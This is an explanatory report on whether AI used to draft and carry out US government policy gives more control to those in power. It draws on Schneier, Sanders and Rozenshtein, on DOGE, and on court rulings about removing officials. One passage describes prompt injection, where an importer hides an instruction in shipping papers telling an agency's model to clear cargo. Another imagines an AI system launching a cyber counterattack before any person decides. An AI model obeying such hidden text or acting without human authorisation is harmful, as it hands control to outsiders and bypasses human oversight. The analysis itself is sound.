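# Whether AI that drafts and carries out policy gives more control to whoever holds power

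## How a policy becomes government action, and where AI is used

Policy enactment covers every step from a political decision to its effect, as officials draft a law or rule, adopt it and carry it out. About two million people do this work in the US federal government alone. Since the arrival of large language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT that write text in answer to a typed request), governments have begun to give parts of the work to software. This raises the question of who gains control if software does work that once needed thousands of officials.

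The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that using AI to draft and carry out policy gives more control to any faction in power, meaning whichever party, group or leader currently directs the government. Others doubt that only the faction in power gains, or that its gain is something to fear. Much of the dispute is about what officials contribute besides labour. Many people must draft, check, sign or deliver a policy before it takes effect, and any of them can delay it, question it or refuse. Such delay, questioning and refusal is called bureaucratic friction. To follow one policy from start to finish, suppose a new US president has promised to loosen the federal limits on consumer fireworks.

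### Drafting

The president can seek a statute or a regulation. Congress has to pass a statute, and legislators can amend the plan, delay it or vote it down. A regulation is a binding rule that an executive agency writes under powers a statute has already given it. Agencies write, change and repeal regulations through a process called rulemaking. The Consumer Product Safety Commission already has powers over fireworks, so the president will probably start there.

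Agency staff first decide whether a rule is needed, as Chenok and Huth explain in *How Can AI Improve The Regulatory Process?* (2023). They then gather research and data to support the analysis, which officials call establishing the record, and draft the text. Some rules run to more than 1,000 pages and take years. Most of the people who do this work are career civil servants, who stay on when a new president takes office. Political appointees, whom the president chooses and can dismiss at will, rank above them. WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) reports that there are about 4,000 appointees.

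None of the career staff can veto the fireworks plan. But an economist at the commission who thinks the injury figures are evidence against it can say so, and an agency lawyer can warn that the statute does not allow the change. An appointee who overrides them still needs someone to write a justification that will withstand later scrutiny, and the people best able to write it may be the ones who objected.

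Agencies can use AI to search existing rules, sift evidence and write. Chenok and Huth recommended it for finding old rules that need revision, and federal staff have since used a tool to find rules to cut. *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay that the Washington research institute Brookings published in ChatGPT's first months, suggested that the Environmental Protection Agency could train a model further on its own past answers to public comments. Staff would then outline a response and have the model turn it into regulatory prose. Brookings also compared such a model to the private contractors who already draft some rules, and asked how much of the government's "thinking work" anyone outside it should do. A model trained on decades of old rules might reinforce the status quo, which would be little help to a president who wants to repeal them. But the essay was based on GPT-3.5, which newer models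 surpassed long ago.

Legislators can use the same help. A city council in Brazil has passed an ordinance that ChatGPT wrote.

### Adoption

Adopting a statute normally requires votes in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Most regulations go through notice and comment, in which the agency must publish the proposed rule, take comments from the public and answer the significant ones. Agencies look for facts and arguments rather than tallying comments as votes, so a thousand identical letters carry little more weight than one, while a single comment with good injury data may oblige the commission to redo part of its analysis. Large numbers of comments also take time to process. One 2020 rulemaking under the National Environmental Policy Act drew over 1.1 million, according to Chenok and Huth.

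Agencies have long used AI to sort those comments. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled contractors photocopying comments and clipping them into categories, a job that language software now does quickly. But whoever sets up the sorting influences what decision-makers read. In the same article, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, warned that officials could have a tool discard every comment that mentions race or gender. He gave no example of an agency doing this.

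People outside government can use AI too. Brookings pointed out that a mass campaign can now make one point in thousands of different wordings, which strains the software that agencies use to group similar comments. That could appeal to anyone who wants to slow a rule down. The government's comment website offers some protection, with a test to keep out bots and a limit of 500 submissions an hour through its automated channel. Still, at this stage AI makes it easier both to create obstacles and to get past them.

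People harmed by a rule can then challenge it in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make decisions, they can ask a judge to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge is supposed to check whether the agency explained itself and reasonably connected the evidence to its decision, not whether looser fireworks limits are a good idea. *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, gives an example. In *NTEU v. Horner*, a federal appeals court rejected a decision to take certain government jobs out of competitive hiring because the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, had not supported its claim that new examinations would cost too much. Judges also decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Until the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision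 of 2024, they had to accept an agency's reading if it was reasonable.

Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, argued in Government Executive that AI could get agencies into trouble at this point, because a judge cannot trace how an opaque system reached its result. The worry is fair where the system chose the outcome, but weaker where officials chose it and used AI to write the text, since the court looks at the agency's reasons and a model can help state them clearly.

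A president can avoid part of this procedure by issuing an executive order. Courts have treated the president as outside the Act's definition of an "agency", so the order needs no notice and comment. The Congressional Research Service adds that agencies carrying out the order through their own final actions would probably still have to follow the Act. An order could therefore tell the commission to start work on fireworks, but the commission itself would have to change the rule.

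### Execution

If the new rule survives, inspectors still have to choose which shipments to open, and lawyers which importers to pursue. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide how, when or whether to apply a rule in a given case. Inspectors who dislike the looser limits can strictly enforce what remains of them, while others may stop looking for violations.

Political leaders can try to override resistance at this stage, and courts can intervene. Department of Homeland Security officials told the leaders of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to plan for a 50% staff cut despite objections from FEMA supervisors, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026). Judge Susan Illston found that the plan broke rules adopted after Hurricane Katrina that leave staffing levels to FEMA. The department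 had never carried out the full cut. In other cases, the ruling comes too late to undo much. *Slaughter's Silence* (2026), by the legal scholar Bednar, describes one in which Judge William Alsup held that the administration had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary employees, but declined to reinstate them. By then they had found other jobs and their agencies had changed.

Officials can use AI to help decide cases. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT to say in fewer than 120 characters whether each of a set of National Endowment for the Humanities grants fell under diversity, equity and inclusion, a category officials wanted to eliminate. Government Executive reports that the practice came to light through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

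Formally, ChatGPT was only advising. An advisory tool gives an official a text, a ranking or a recommendation, and nothing happens until the official acts on it. A system that acts cancels the grant, sends the letter refusing a benefit or issues the fine itself. This matters for control because an official who receives advice can refuse to follow it. When the system acts, the chance to refuse moves to the people who set its instructions and switch it on, and there may be very few of them.

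An official who approves hundreds of one-line AI verdicts without opening the files adds little beyond a signature. Chenok and Huth advised that a human should always review AI's analysis of public comments, and noted that existing software lets the reviewer trace a summary back to the original comment. These safeguards help only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree.

### The president's power to remove officials

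Officials' willingness to object depends partly on whether they can be fired for it. US law on that point changed in 2026. The change draws on the unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. The theory's main textual support is the opening of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Bednar explains that under the broadest version of the theory, no officer or employee of the branch could have legal protection against dismissal.

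How far the courts accept the theory depends on an official's rank. Principal officers, such as agency heads, have significant authority, and no other officer directs their work. Inferior officers also have significant authority, but a principal officer supervises them, and everyone else is an employee.

The Supreme Court has now largely adopted the theory for principal officers. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the Court held that Congress cannot require the president to have cause for firing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on to create agencies with some independence from the White House. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution makes the president alone answerable for the executive power, that other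 officials who use it are his assistants, and that he cannot answer for assistants he cannot fire. He cited James Madison's argument in the First Congress for a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the public. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal and that the founding generation disagreed about it.

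The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has the same kind of structure, so the president could probably fire a commissioner who opposes the fireworks plan. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* recounts that the Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook*, on the same day as *Slaughter*, that one of the Federal Reserve's governors could stay. The procedural checks also survive. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, and that Congress could add others, such as requiring a supermajority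 vote within a commission.

*Slaughter* did not settle whether the President can remove lower-ranking officials. Roberts wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", and a broad reading of "subordinates" could include a border agent. Bednar thinks the only defensible reading is limited to principal officers, because the majority did not overrule separate precedents that allow Congress to protect lower-ranking officials from removal. The government had argued for the broader reading.

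In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman held that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that he relied on the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 and long-settled case law about inferior officers. The department intends to appeal, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*.

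The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had instead ruled that the president could remove two immigration judges at will. In June the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court above the board, agreed to review that decision, as Law360 reported in *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*. CBS News reported in August that the court would take up the case in the autumn, in *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*. In December a district judge let another immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

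The administration has removed job protections from some career staff without waiting for the courts to settle the constitutional point. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (2026) issued a rule for a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, whose members keep career jobs but can be dismissed at will. One reason it gave was that some employees obstruct the democratic process by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives". On June 3 President Trump moved about 8,000 posts into the category, far fewer than the 50,000 the agency first estimated. They include regulation writers and attorneys who help set agency policy, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. These people are best placed to delay the fireworks rule while it is still a draft. Several groups have sued.

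Firing staff can also set back the president's own agenda. If the people who know how to write a fireworks rule leave, the rule may never appear, or may appear in a form that a court throws out. Bednar points to research suggesting that presidents advance their agendas more through an agency's capacity than through control over it. The removal power makes officials easier to dismiss, and AI could make it easier for the president to manage without them by doing their work.

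### Lawful control and unlawful seizure

The main subject here is a leader who, like the fireworks president, holds office lawfully and wants the government to do as he directs. An unlawful seizure of power is a separate case, in which a person or group takes office, stays in it, or sets aside the legislature and the courts without any legal right. AI could matter there too, since a coup also needs many people to cooperate.

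A lawful office-holder can still break the law, as judges found in the FEMA and Comey cases. In both, a court could rule against the officials, and the government could comply or appeal. A government that ignored such rulings and kept its orders in force would be moving from the first kind of case towards the second, even though nobody had taken office by force.

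## The view that automation strengthens whoever governs

In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Schneier and Sanders survey how AI could affect campaigns, lawmaking, administration, the courts and citizenship. They think AI amplifies the power of anyone who uses it. Sanders said in a WPSU radio interview, *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), that a government could use AI to administer benefits more efficiently or to impose a programme dictated by a single authoritarian leader.

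Schneier and Sanders expect AI to add more to rulers' power than to anyone else's, because rulers start with more. In Jacobsen's interview, also titled *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Sanders gave the example of the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use AI to create a "comprehensive legislative plan" that spans local and federal law and is updated more often than traditional lawmaking allows. Sanders could ask ChatGPT for a similar plan, but he could not make anyone obey it, however good the software became. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of the book, quotes its more general point that AI lets everyone use their resources more efficiently, which "especially benefits those with the most resources".

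### How control passes through a model's instructions

Their argument about government is more specific, because it concerns the officials a ruler has to work through. Schneier and Sanders, in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, an essay they published the day before the book, make three claims:

1. Human bureaucracies are hard to steer. A new leader's decision has to pass through many layers of a large civil service before it changes anything.
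2. An automated bureaucracy is easy to steer. If an AI model does the work, the leader can redirect it by changing the model's parameters and instructions, which Schneier and Sanders call "trivial".
3. Automation therefore gives the people at the top more control over what happens below them, whatever their politics.

They mean this to apply to democracies as well as to China, which Westerners often cite as the cautionary example.

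Earlier in 2025, Schneier and Sanders explained in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* why bureaucracies are hard to steer. Executive orders often have no real effect until civil servants change what they do, and they compare the size and continuity of the civil service to ballast. Discretion is also spread across many officials. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview with Big Think, Sanders said that the layers of human bureaucracy had sheltered American democracy from authoritarian impulses in the executive branch. He said automated decisions would provide "a central button or lever" that works across all of them.

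The fireworks rule shows how this might work. Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission used a model to read shipping papers and choose which fireworks to inspect. The model would probably receive a few pages of written instructions with each set of papers. Someone could replace a paragraph with the president's looser limits, and the model would apply them to the next shipment at every port. With human inspectors, the commission would have to send out guidance, train people and rely on supervisors to notice who was ignoring it. A model's parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, are harder to change than its instructions, but the commission could also replace the whole model.

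Easy steering helps the leader only if the leader sets the instructions, and sometimes nobody at the top does. Schneier and Sanders themselves point out that the Brazilian city councillor who had ChatGPT draft a bill didn't ask anyone's permission, and that a US federal judge didn't either when he used AI to help him interpret the law. Schneier told Jacobsen that a judge who uses AI to help write opinions will choose one that shares the judge's values, as people do when they choose human assistants. If every inspector at the commission chose a personal AI assistant this way, the president would find the commission no easier to direct than before, and possibly harder, since each inspector could get more done. The argument therefore fits systems that an agency's leadership commissions and configures for everyone, but it fits poorly with the many small uses that officials adopt on their own.

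The companies that build the models may also hold some of the control. They decide how a model works, what data it learns from and which instructions it will follow, and Schneier and Sanders warned that they could change a model's biases without anyone outside noticing. A president might then have to share control with a supplier. But Schneier and Sanders also said these companies were vulnerable to political coercion and keen to win leaders' favour, so a president who lacks direct control of a model may still get his way by pressuring its maker. By June 2026, in an essay that appears among Schneier's *Entries Tagged "Rewiring Democracy"* (2026), they were calling the concentration of power, wealth and control among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI. That concern is separate from the one about governments, since a company and a president could want different things.

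### Why approval follows political sides

People usually judge a tool of government together with the government using it. Schneier and Sanders mention Ohio, where officials used AI to revise the state's administrative code and presented the project as routine cleanup. They write that the same technology could remove language that burdens business, or language that protects some class of people. Their point is that people will like or despise automating such policies depending on whether they side with those in power.

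People can easily confuse whether a policy is good with whether anyone should be able to enact it so easily. A voter who wants looser limits on fireworks will probably welcome software that overcomes resistance to loosening them, but the next president could use the same software to stop fireworks imports almost entirely. Her approval reflects her view of fireworks, so it is a poor guide to whether presidents should have this power. The same is true of her neighbour's opposition to the software if he objects to it because he hates fireworks. If both changed their minds about the software after an election, it would be no safer or more dangerous than before.

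Schneier seems to object to the power itself. *The Godfather of Security, Bruce Schneier, Rewires Democracy* (2025), a summary of a recorded interview with him, locates the problem in the system that allows such concentration of power, not in the individual. This is slightly at odds with *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay in which he and Sanders blamed the aims of the people behind DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, more than the technology. They argued that a different administration could do good with the same technology, and asked for better leaders and more transparency. Both positions can be right, because a government's aims determine which policies it pursues, while the system determines how far it can push them. If so, electing better leaders would not remove the danger, since worse ones could win later.

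It is plausible that public approval of automated government depends on which political side is in power, though Schneier and Sanders offer little evidence for this. Their closest evidence is a remark in *AI in Government* that, according to some surveys, the American left has become more resistant than the right to developing AI and more pessimistic about its effects. They partly blame DOGE for this polarisation. But attitudes to AI in general are different from attitudes to automated government, and people on the left may simply distrust the companies that sell AI. A pollster could test the claim by describing the same automated process to everyone and varying only the party in charge. Some people would presumably object whichever party was in charge, as Schneier does.

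### What changes when power changes hands

Schneier and Sanders gave their warning about transfers of power in February 2025, three weeks into Trump's second term. The Washington Post had reported that DOGE was running sensitive government data through AI programs to find spending to cut. An official tracking the team told the newspaper that DOGE's ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines".

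Trump was pushing tens of thousands of people to leave the government in order to change what it did. Schneier and Sanders were concerned that he might be the last president who needed to, because if AI had widely replaced those workers, a successor could get the same effect by switching models or rewriting the rules they operated by. For example, a single change to the prompt that instructs a model could redirect a welfare programme to systematically favour one group over another. One instruction could change whom immigration agencies investigate and detain. Regulators could also turn their attention towards or away from a particular company on a whim.

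The stakes of an election depend on how fast the winner can change things as well as on how much. As long as change requires retraining or replacing thousands of officials, the losing side can expect much of what it values to survive until the next vote. If AI removed that delay, the losers would face the winner's programme almost at once. Losing would be worse, so a governing party would have a stronger reason to avoid leaving office. Schneier and Sanders did not take that last step, but it follows fairly directly from their premise. They also conceded that fast change has a benefit, since new leaders could quickly carry out what their voters wanted.

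The warning depends on AI replacing officials on a large scale, which had not happened at the time. Seven months later, *AI in Government* reported that DOGE had saved little and produced few successful examples of automation. New instructions to an AI also would not change the written law. If the commission's regulation still set strict limits on fireworks, a model instructed to ignore them would break the regulation at every port, and an importer's competitor could take the commission to court. The president could act faster, perhaps for several months before a judge ruled, but would gain no new legal authority.

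### An illustration with five layers of officials

Small losses of intent at each layer of government can compound into a large one, even when no official is especially disobedient. In an example with percentages invented for this report, an order from the president passes through five layers: an agency head, a division director, a regional manager, a supervisor and an inspector. If each layer carries out 90% of the intent that reaches it, 59% survives to the end (0.9 to the fifth power). If AI does the work of every layer and carries out 99% each time, 95% survives (0.99 to the fifth power).

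Partial automation achieves less. With AI in three layers and people in the other two, 79% of the intent survives. If the officials in any one layer refuse outright, nothing gets through, even if every other layer complies. A president who wants to rely on AI therefore still has to consider the few people left in the chain.

The calculation assumes that a single number can measure intent, that every layer loses the same share, that nobody further down restores what someone above has dropped, and that each layer's losses fall evenly on what remains of the order. The last assumption matters a lot, as the table shows.

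| How the losses combine | Survives at 90% per layer | Survives at 99% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer loses a share of whatever reaches it | 59% | 95% |
| Every layer drops the same part of the order | 90% | 99% |
| Every layer drops a different part of the order | 50% | 95% |

Automation might add 45 percentage points or only nine. Civil servants with similar training will often object to the same parts of an order, such as a clause that agency lawyers think is illegal. Once the first layer has dropped that clause, the other layers have little left to resist. The gain may therefore be closer to nine points. In that case, a president who could persuade or replace one layer would get much of the benefit without AI.

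The calculation also counts everything officials leave out as a loss, although some of it should be left out. An inspector who departs from the president's instructions by refusing to approve a leaking crate of rockets is probably not going against anything the president wanted.

This view also leaves out errors that appear everywhere at once. If 10,000 inspection decisions each have a separate 1% chance of going wrong, about 100 will be wrong, scattered across the country. If one badly worded instruction has a 1% chance of spoiling all 10,000, usually none will be wrong, but occasionally all of them will. The average is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous. Diab, in a review also called *Rewiring Democracy*, recalls Australia's Robodebt episode, in which hundreds of thousands of people received mistaken notices to repay benefits. An official who makes this kind of mistake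 affects only the files on one desk, and a colleague who handles the same question correctly may notice the difference.

### Whether new instructions work reliably

The most doubtful part of the argument is that a leader can steer an automated bureaucracy just by changing its instructions. That requires a model to apply a new instruction correctly across many cases, including ones its writers didn't foresee. Schneier himself gives some of the reasons to doubt this.

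Schneier told Jacobsen in September 2025 that nobody could yet trust an AI system's output to be free of manipulation. The main problem he named was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them. A fireworks importer could add a line to its shipping papers telling the commission's model to clear the cargo, and if the model complied, the importer would control the decision. Schneier said that current technology offered no solution and that any AI that might encounter untrusted data was vulnerable. Almost everything a government agency reads comes from people who want something from it, so a large share of the work it might automate would be vulnerable.

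A leader might also struggle to find out whether an instruction had taken effect. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* quotes the book's admission that even the engineers who build AI systems cannot explain why the systems produce the output they do. Diab describes such systems as deciding "on a probabilistic basis". He worries about whether the public will accept their decisions, but a president has reason to worry too, because two nearly identical shipments might be treated differently under the same instruction. The only way to check would be to review the decisions, and an agency that had dismissed most of its inspectors would have few people left who could judge them.

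The book doesn't settle the matter either. In a September 2025 post, Schneier wrote that much of it was speculation and that it generally took an optimistic view of AI's capabilities, because discussing how society might change requires a little optimism. The reviewer in *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* complains that the book lists products without evaluating how well they perform. That is a serious gap in an argument about obedience, because an agency can buy a product that doesn't do what the agency's head wants.

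These expert judgments and criticisms, however, do not show how often a model follows a changed instruction correctly. DOGE's poor record is little help, because a team can fail to automate an agency for many reasons before anyone learns whether the finished system would have followed orders. In a better test, researchers would change one rule, have the model decide several thousand files that officials had already decided, and count how many decisions changed correctly and how many changed when they should not have. They would need to repeat the test with files written to mislead the model. The results would go out of date quickly. Schneier told Big Think that whatever people know about these technologies was either wrong three months ago or will be wrong three months from now, and his own verdict on prompt injection is more than a year old.

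The best reply on Schneier and Sanders's behalf is that a model only has to be more obedient than the people it replaces. According to Diab, they make a similar comparison when they discuss administration, judging AI against existing bureaucratic processes, which are frequently opaque, biased or prone to error, rather than against an ideal process. They were defending the quality of AI's decisions, but the same reasoning applies to control. In the five-layer illustration, a single model that replaced the whole chain would have to carry out only 60% of the president's intent to do better than the officials did.

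A model's failures may also be easier for a leader to tolerate than resistance from officials. Officials who oppose a policy tend to resist most on the parts that matter most to the president, and they can warn journalists or Congress about what they have seen. If a model misreads 5% of shipping papers, those errors aren't meant to obstruct the policy. The president's staff could test a new instruction on last year's shipments, see where it went wrong and rewrite it the same afternoon.

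This reply is fairly convincing for large numbers of routine decisions, where a leader can tolerate some mistakes and fix the instruction later. It is much less convincing where the people affected have money at stake and can write text that the model reads. Importers would keep testing the commission's model for wording that gets their cargo through, and any wording that worked at one port would work at every port that used the same model.

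## The view that it strengthens the executive over the other branches

Schneier and Sanders's argument could apply to any government. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues more narrowly that AI will concentrate power in the US presidency at the expense of Congress and the courts.

Like Schneier and Sanders, Rozenshtein thinks the federal bureaucracy is hard to steer. A former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, he thinks this is mainly because nobody can supervise millions of people. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, fresh from the army, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

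If Rozenshtein is right, the legal fight over the unitary executive theory matters less than it seems. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, he correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would let the president fire the heads of independent agencies. But he thought the president's real control over the staff below them would still be quite limited. He expects AI could remove much of that limit within three to five years, even if it doesn't match human intelligence in general.

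His lecture describes five mechanisms. Four extend what a president can do: emergency powers, government messaging, secrecy in national security and full enforcement of the law. The other is a model of the president's preferences, which would give the president control over how officials use those powers.

### Emergencies, messaging and secrecy

Presidents have wide powers in an emergency, and courts usually defer to them. Rozenshtein argues that these powers used to be tolerable because emergencies were rare and eventually ended. He expects AI to help foreign adversaries attack power grids, banks and water systems so often that the emergency becomes permanent, with surveillance started in response to one attack still running when the next begins. He also mentions that more than 40 national emergencies are already in force. This seems to weaken his argument, because presidents could already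 keep emergencies going for years without AI.

Rozenshtein begins his discussion of messaging with the Supreme Court's position that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Until recently, sending more messages required more staff, but AI can write a different one for every citizen at almost no cost. In his example, a presidential scandal breaks in 2027. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, while the law student next door reads that it is a partisan witch hunt. Rozenshtein also imagines officials persuading social media companies to bury news of the hearings. It is less clear that the same legal doctrine would protect this, because it is a different act from speaking.

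On national security, Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" to describe an AI system that even its designers can't fully explain, inside a second box of government secrecy. He imagines a foreign probe of the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects it, picks a counterattack and disrupts the other country's military networks within about three minutes. The president learns of it over breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN. Congress clearly loses power in this scenario, but it is less clear that the president gains any, since she didn't decide anything either. She would gain power only if she had real control over the system's standing instructions.

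### How full enforcement changes policy without a new law

The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and, in Rozenshtein's estimate, millions of regulations. No government has had enough staff to punish every violation. Legislators know this when they set penalties, and they may choose a harsh one because they expect prosecutors to save it for serious cases and ignore the rest. If AI could detect every violation, the government would punish far more people without any change in the law.

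Suppose 100,000 people a year break a rule that carries a $500 fine, and inspectors catch 2% of them. The government then fines 2,000 people a total of $1 million. If software caught everyone and sent out the notices, the total would rise to $50 million without a vote in Congress. Many people would presumably start obeying the rule, which would also be a large change.

Rozenshtein gives the example of a president who tells the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that identifies every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and a president could argue that enforcing everything is a thorough way of doing this, or even that the Constitution now demands it. Rozenshtein concedes that such a system might be fairer in some ways, since it could treat identical violations the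 same way.

This would shift power away from Congress because legislators used to get leniency without writing it into the statute. If they disliked the new severity, they would have to pass a law to reduce it, and they would need two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoed it. The president could meanwhile fully enforce visa rules but not pollution rules. But opponents might have a better chance of forcing an agency to act in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, reasoning in part that agencies have scarce resources. An agency whose software finds every violation would have a weaker excuse for ignoring some of them.

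Finding violations also often takes less work than acting on them. To deport someone who has overstayed a visa, officials still have to locate him, detain him and put him on a plane, and he may be entitled to a hearing first. Full enforcement is therefore much more plausible where the government can impose the penalty by letter, as with a fine or the loss of a benefit.

### A model of the president's preferences

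The part of the lecture most relevant to policy enactment describes what Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", an example of a presidential preference model. Such a model is an AI system trained on material such as a leader's speeches, policy statements, executive orders and social media posts, and used to apply the leader's likely wishes to decisions across government. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that developers could give recent remarks more weight than old ones. Agencies would run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model to check whether they matched the president's priorities. In a stricter version, officials would have to clear a decision with the model before adopting it.

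The model would also cover matters the president has never thought about. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues, and officials settle everything else. In one of his examples, the model would compare an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on wetlands permits with the president's energy policy.

He doesn't spell out the steps, but they might go as follows. EPA staff draft a memo recommending that landowners get a permit before they fill in small wetlands that dry out every summer. The president has never mentioned such wetlands, but he has complained in dozens of speeches that permits hold up pipelines. The model therefore marks the memo as contrary to his priorities and suggests an exemption. The staff can rewrite the memo or ask a political appointee to overrule the model. Most will probably rewrite it, because few people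 want to explain to an appointee why they disagree with the president.

As with the fireworks rule, the agency still has to justify the exemption to the public and the courts, and it can't use a prediction of what the president would like as evidence about wetlands.

Rozenshtein expects the model to drift from what the president wants, so he proposes that the White House sample the model's recent decisions and ask the president about them. The president might look at the wetlands exemption, remember that duck hunters vote for him, and reverse it. The developers would then correct the model to give hunting more weight in similar cases.

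Sampling would catch this mistake only if the sample happened to include it. Suppose the model rules on 10,000 decisions a month, 50 of them about wetlands, and an aide picks 20 at random to show the president. The chance that any of the 20 concerns wetlands is only about 10%. The aide could do better by choosing some from every subject, or by asking agencies which verdicts surprised them. But the aide would then have considerable influence over what the president corrects, as would whoever chose the speeches for the model to learn from. Where the president has no view at all, the model's "presidential opinion" might depend more on these people than on the president.

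Rozenshtein guesses that 99% of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as Social Security claims. He told Goldsmith that it "would not be rocket science" to build a model to score every asylum application. Trump could set it to refuse everyone, and a President Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez could set it to approve far more.

A preference model would make the other powers in the lecture easier to use, because a president who declared an emergency could have every agency act on it at once. In an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Rozenshtein described a whole branch that "thinks with the President's mind". He means this as a warning to supporters of the unitary executive theory. The Supreme Court has justified presidential control partly by noting that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. By that reasoning,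 a machine that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be a great gain in accountability. Rozenshtein thinks this shows that something is wrong with the theory, but people who want elected presidents to get their way may accept the conclusion.

### What happened to the federal employees' emails

Rozenshtein describes an example he calls "real, not hypothetical". In January 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees deferred resignation in an email titled "Fork in the Road". According to his lecture, DOGE used Llama 2, a model that Meta lets others download and run, to review and classify the replies. He adds that DOGE then asked employees to list what they had done each week and used AI to judge whether their work was "mission critical".

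The evidence for this is weaker than the lecture suggests. Six weeks later, Rozenshtein spoke to Goldsmith and connected Llama 2 with the weekly emails instead. He said he was relying on public reporting and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

The best first-hand account of the email system is the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025). The auditors found that a specialist ran scripts on one workstation to send the emails and analyse the replies. They do not list a language model among the system's components, although a script can easily pass text to one.

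For the weekly emails, reporters and officials gave conflicting accounts:

- NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cited three unnamed sources in February 2025 who expected a language model to read the replies and decide which jobs were necessary.
- Elon Musk, who led DOGE, denied it. "No LLM needed here," he wrote, in a post that uPolitics quoted, explaining that the email only checked whether employees "had a pulse".
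- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said that summer that the use of AI had been "very light" and probably mostly for summaries, in an interview for FedScoop's *OPM’s Scott Kupor*. He had been in the job for two weeks and sounded unsure.

Someone therefore probably used AI to summarise some of the replies. But neither Kupor nor the auditors confirmed that AI judged whose work mattered, and Rozenshtein's argument depends on that.

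He then reasons that a system able to judge whether work is critical could also judge tone, loyalty or dissent. Fortune's *Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025) cites a Reuters story in which two unnamed people said DOGE was already using AI this way at the EPA. DOGE did not answer Fortune's questions. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Musk’s DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025) adds, also from an unnamed source, that Musk had suggested before the election that an AI system built on government data could "do the work" of federal employees.

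Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE* says the Army confirmed to Wired that it was using a tool called CamoGPT, reportedly to scan its records for references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility programmes. This narrower use resembles Rozenshtein's check on whether documents match the president's priorities, but an ordinary keyword search could do much of the same work.

The audit is stronger evidence that a few people at the top can act quickly. New leaders arrived at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on January 20, 2025, and four days later they could email the entire federal workforce. Only the chief information officer and the acting director approved the system, and they bypassed two boards that normally review such changes. The agency replied that technology should not be "captive to inflexible bureaucratic processes". Its officials also made the system hard to investigate.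 According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General, they interrupted the specialist while he was demonstrating it and missed the deadlines for all eight of the auditors' requests for information.

But emailing everyone did not make everyone obey. Musk threatened to treat silence as resignation, yet some agencies told their staff to answer carefully and others told them not to answer at all, according to FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets ‘five bullets’ emails for federal workers*. The Office of Personnel Management dropped the emails in August. Bureaucratic friction defeated this attempt at central control, largely because the system still needed millions of people to reply.

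### What the public could lose if AI replaced officials

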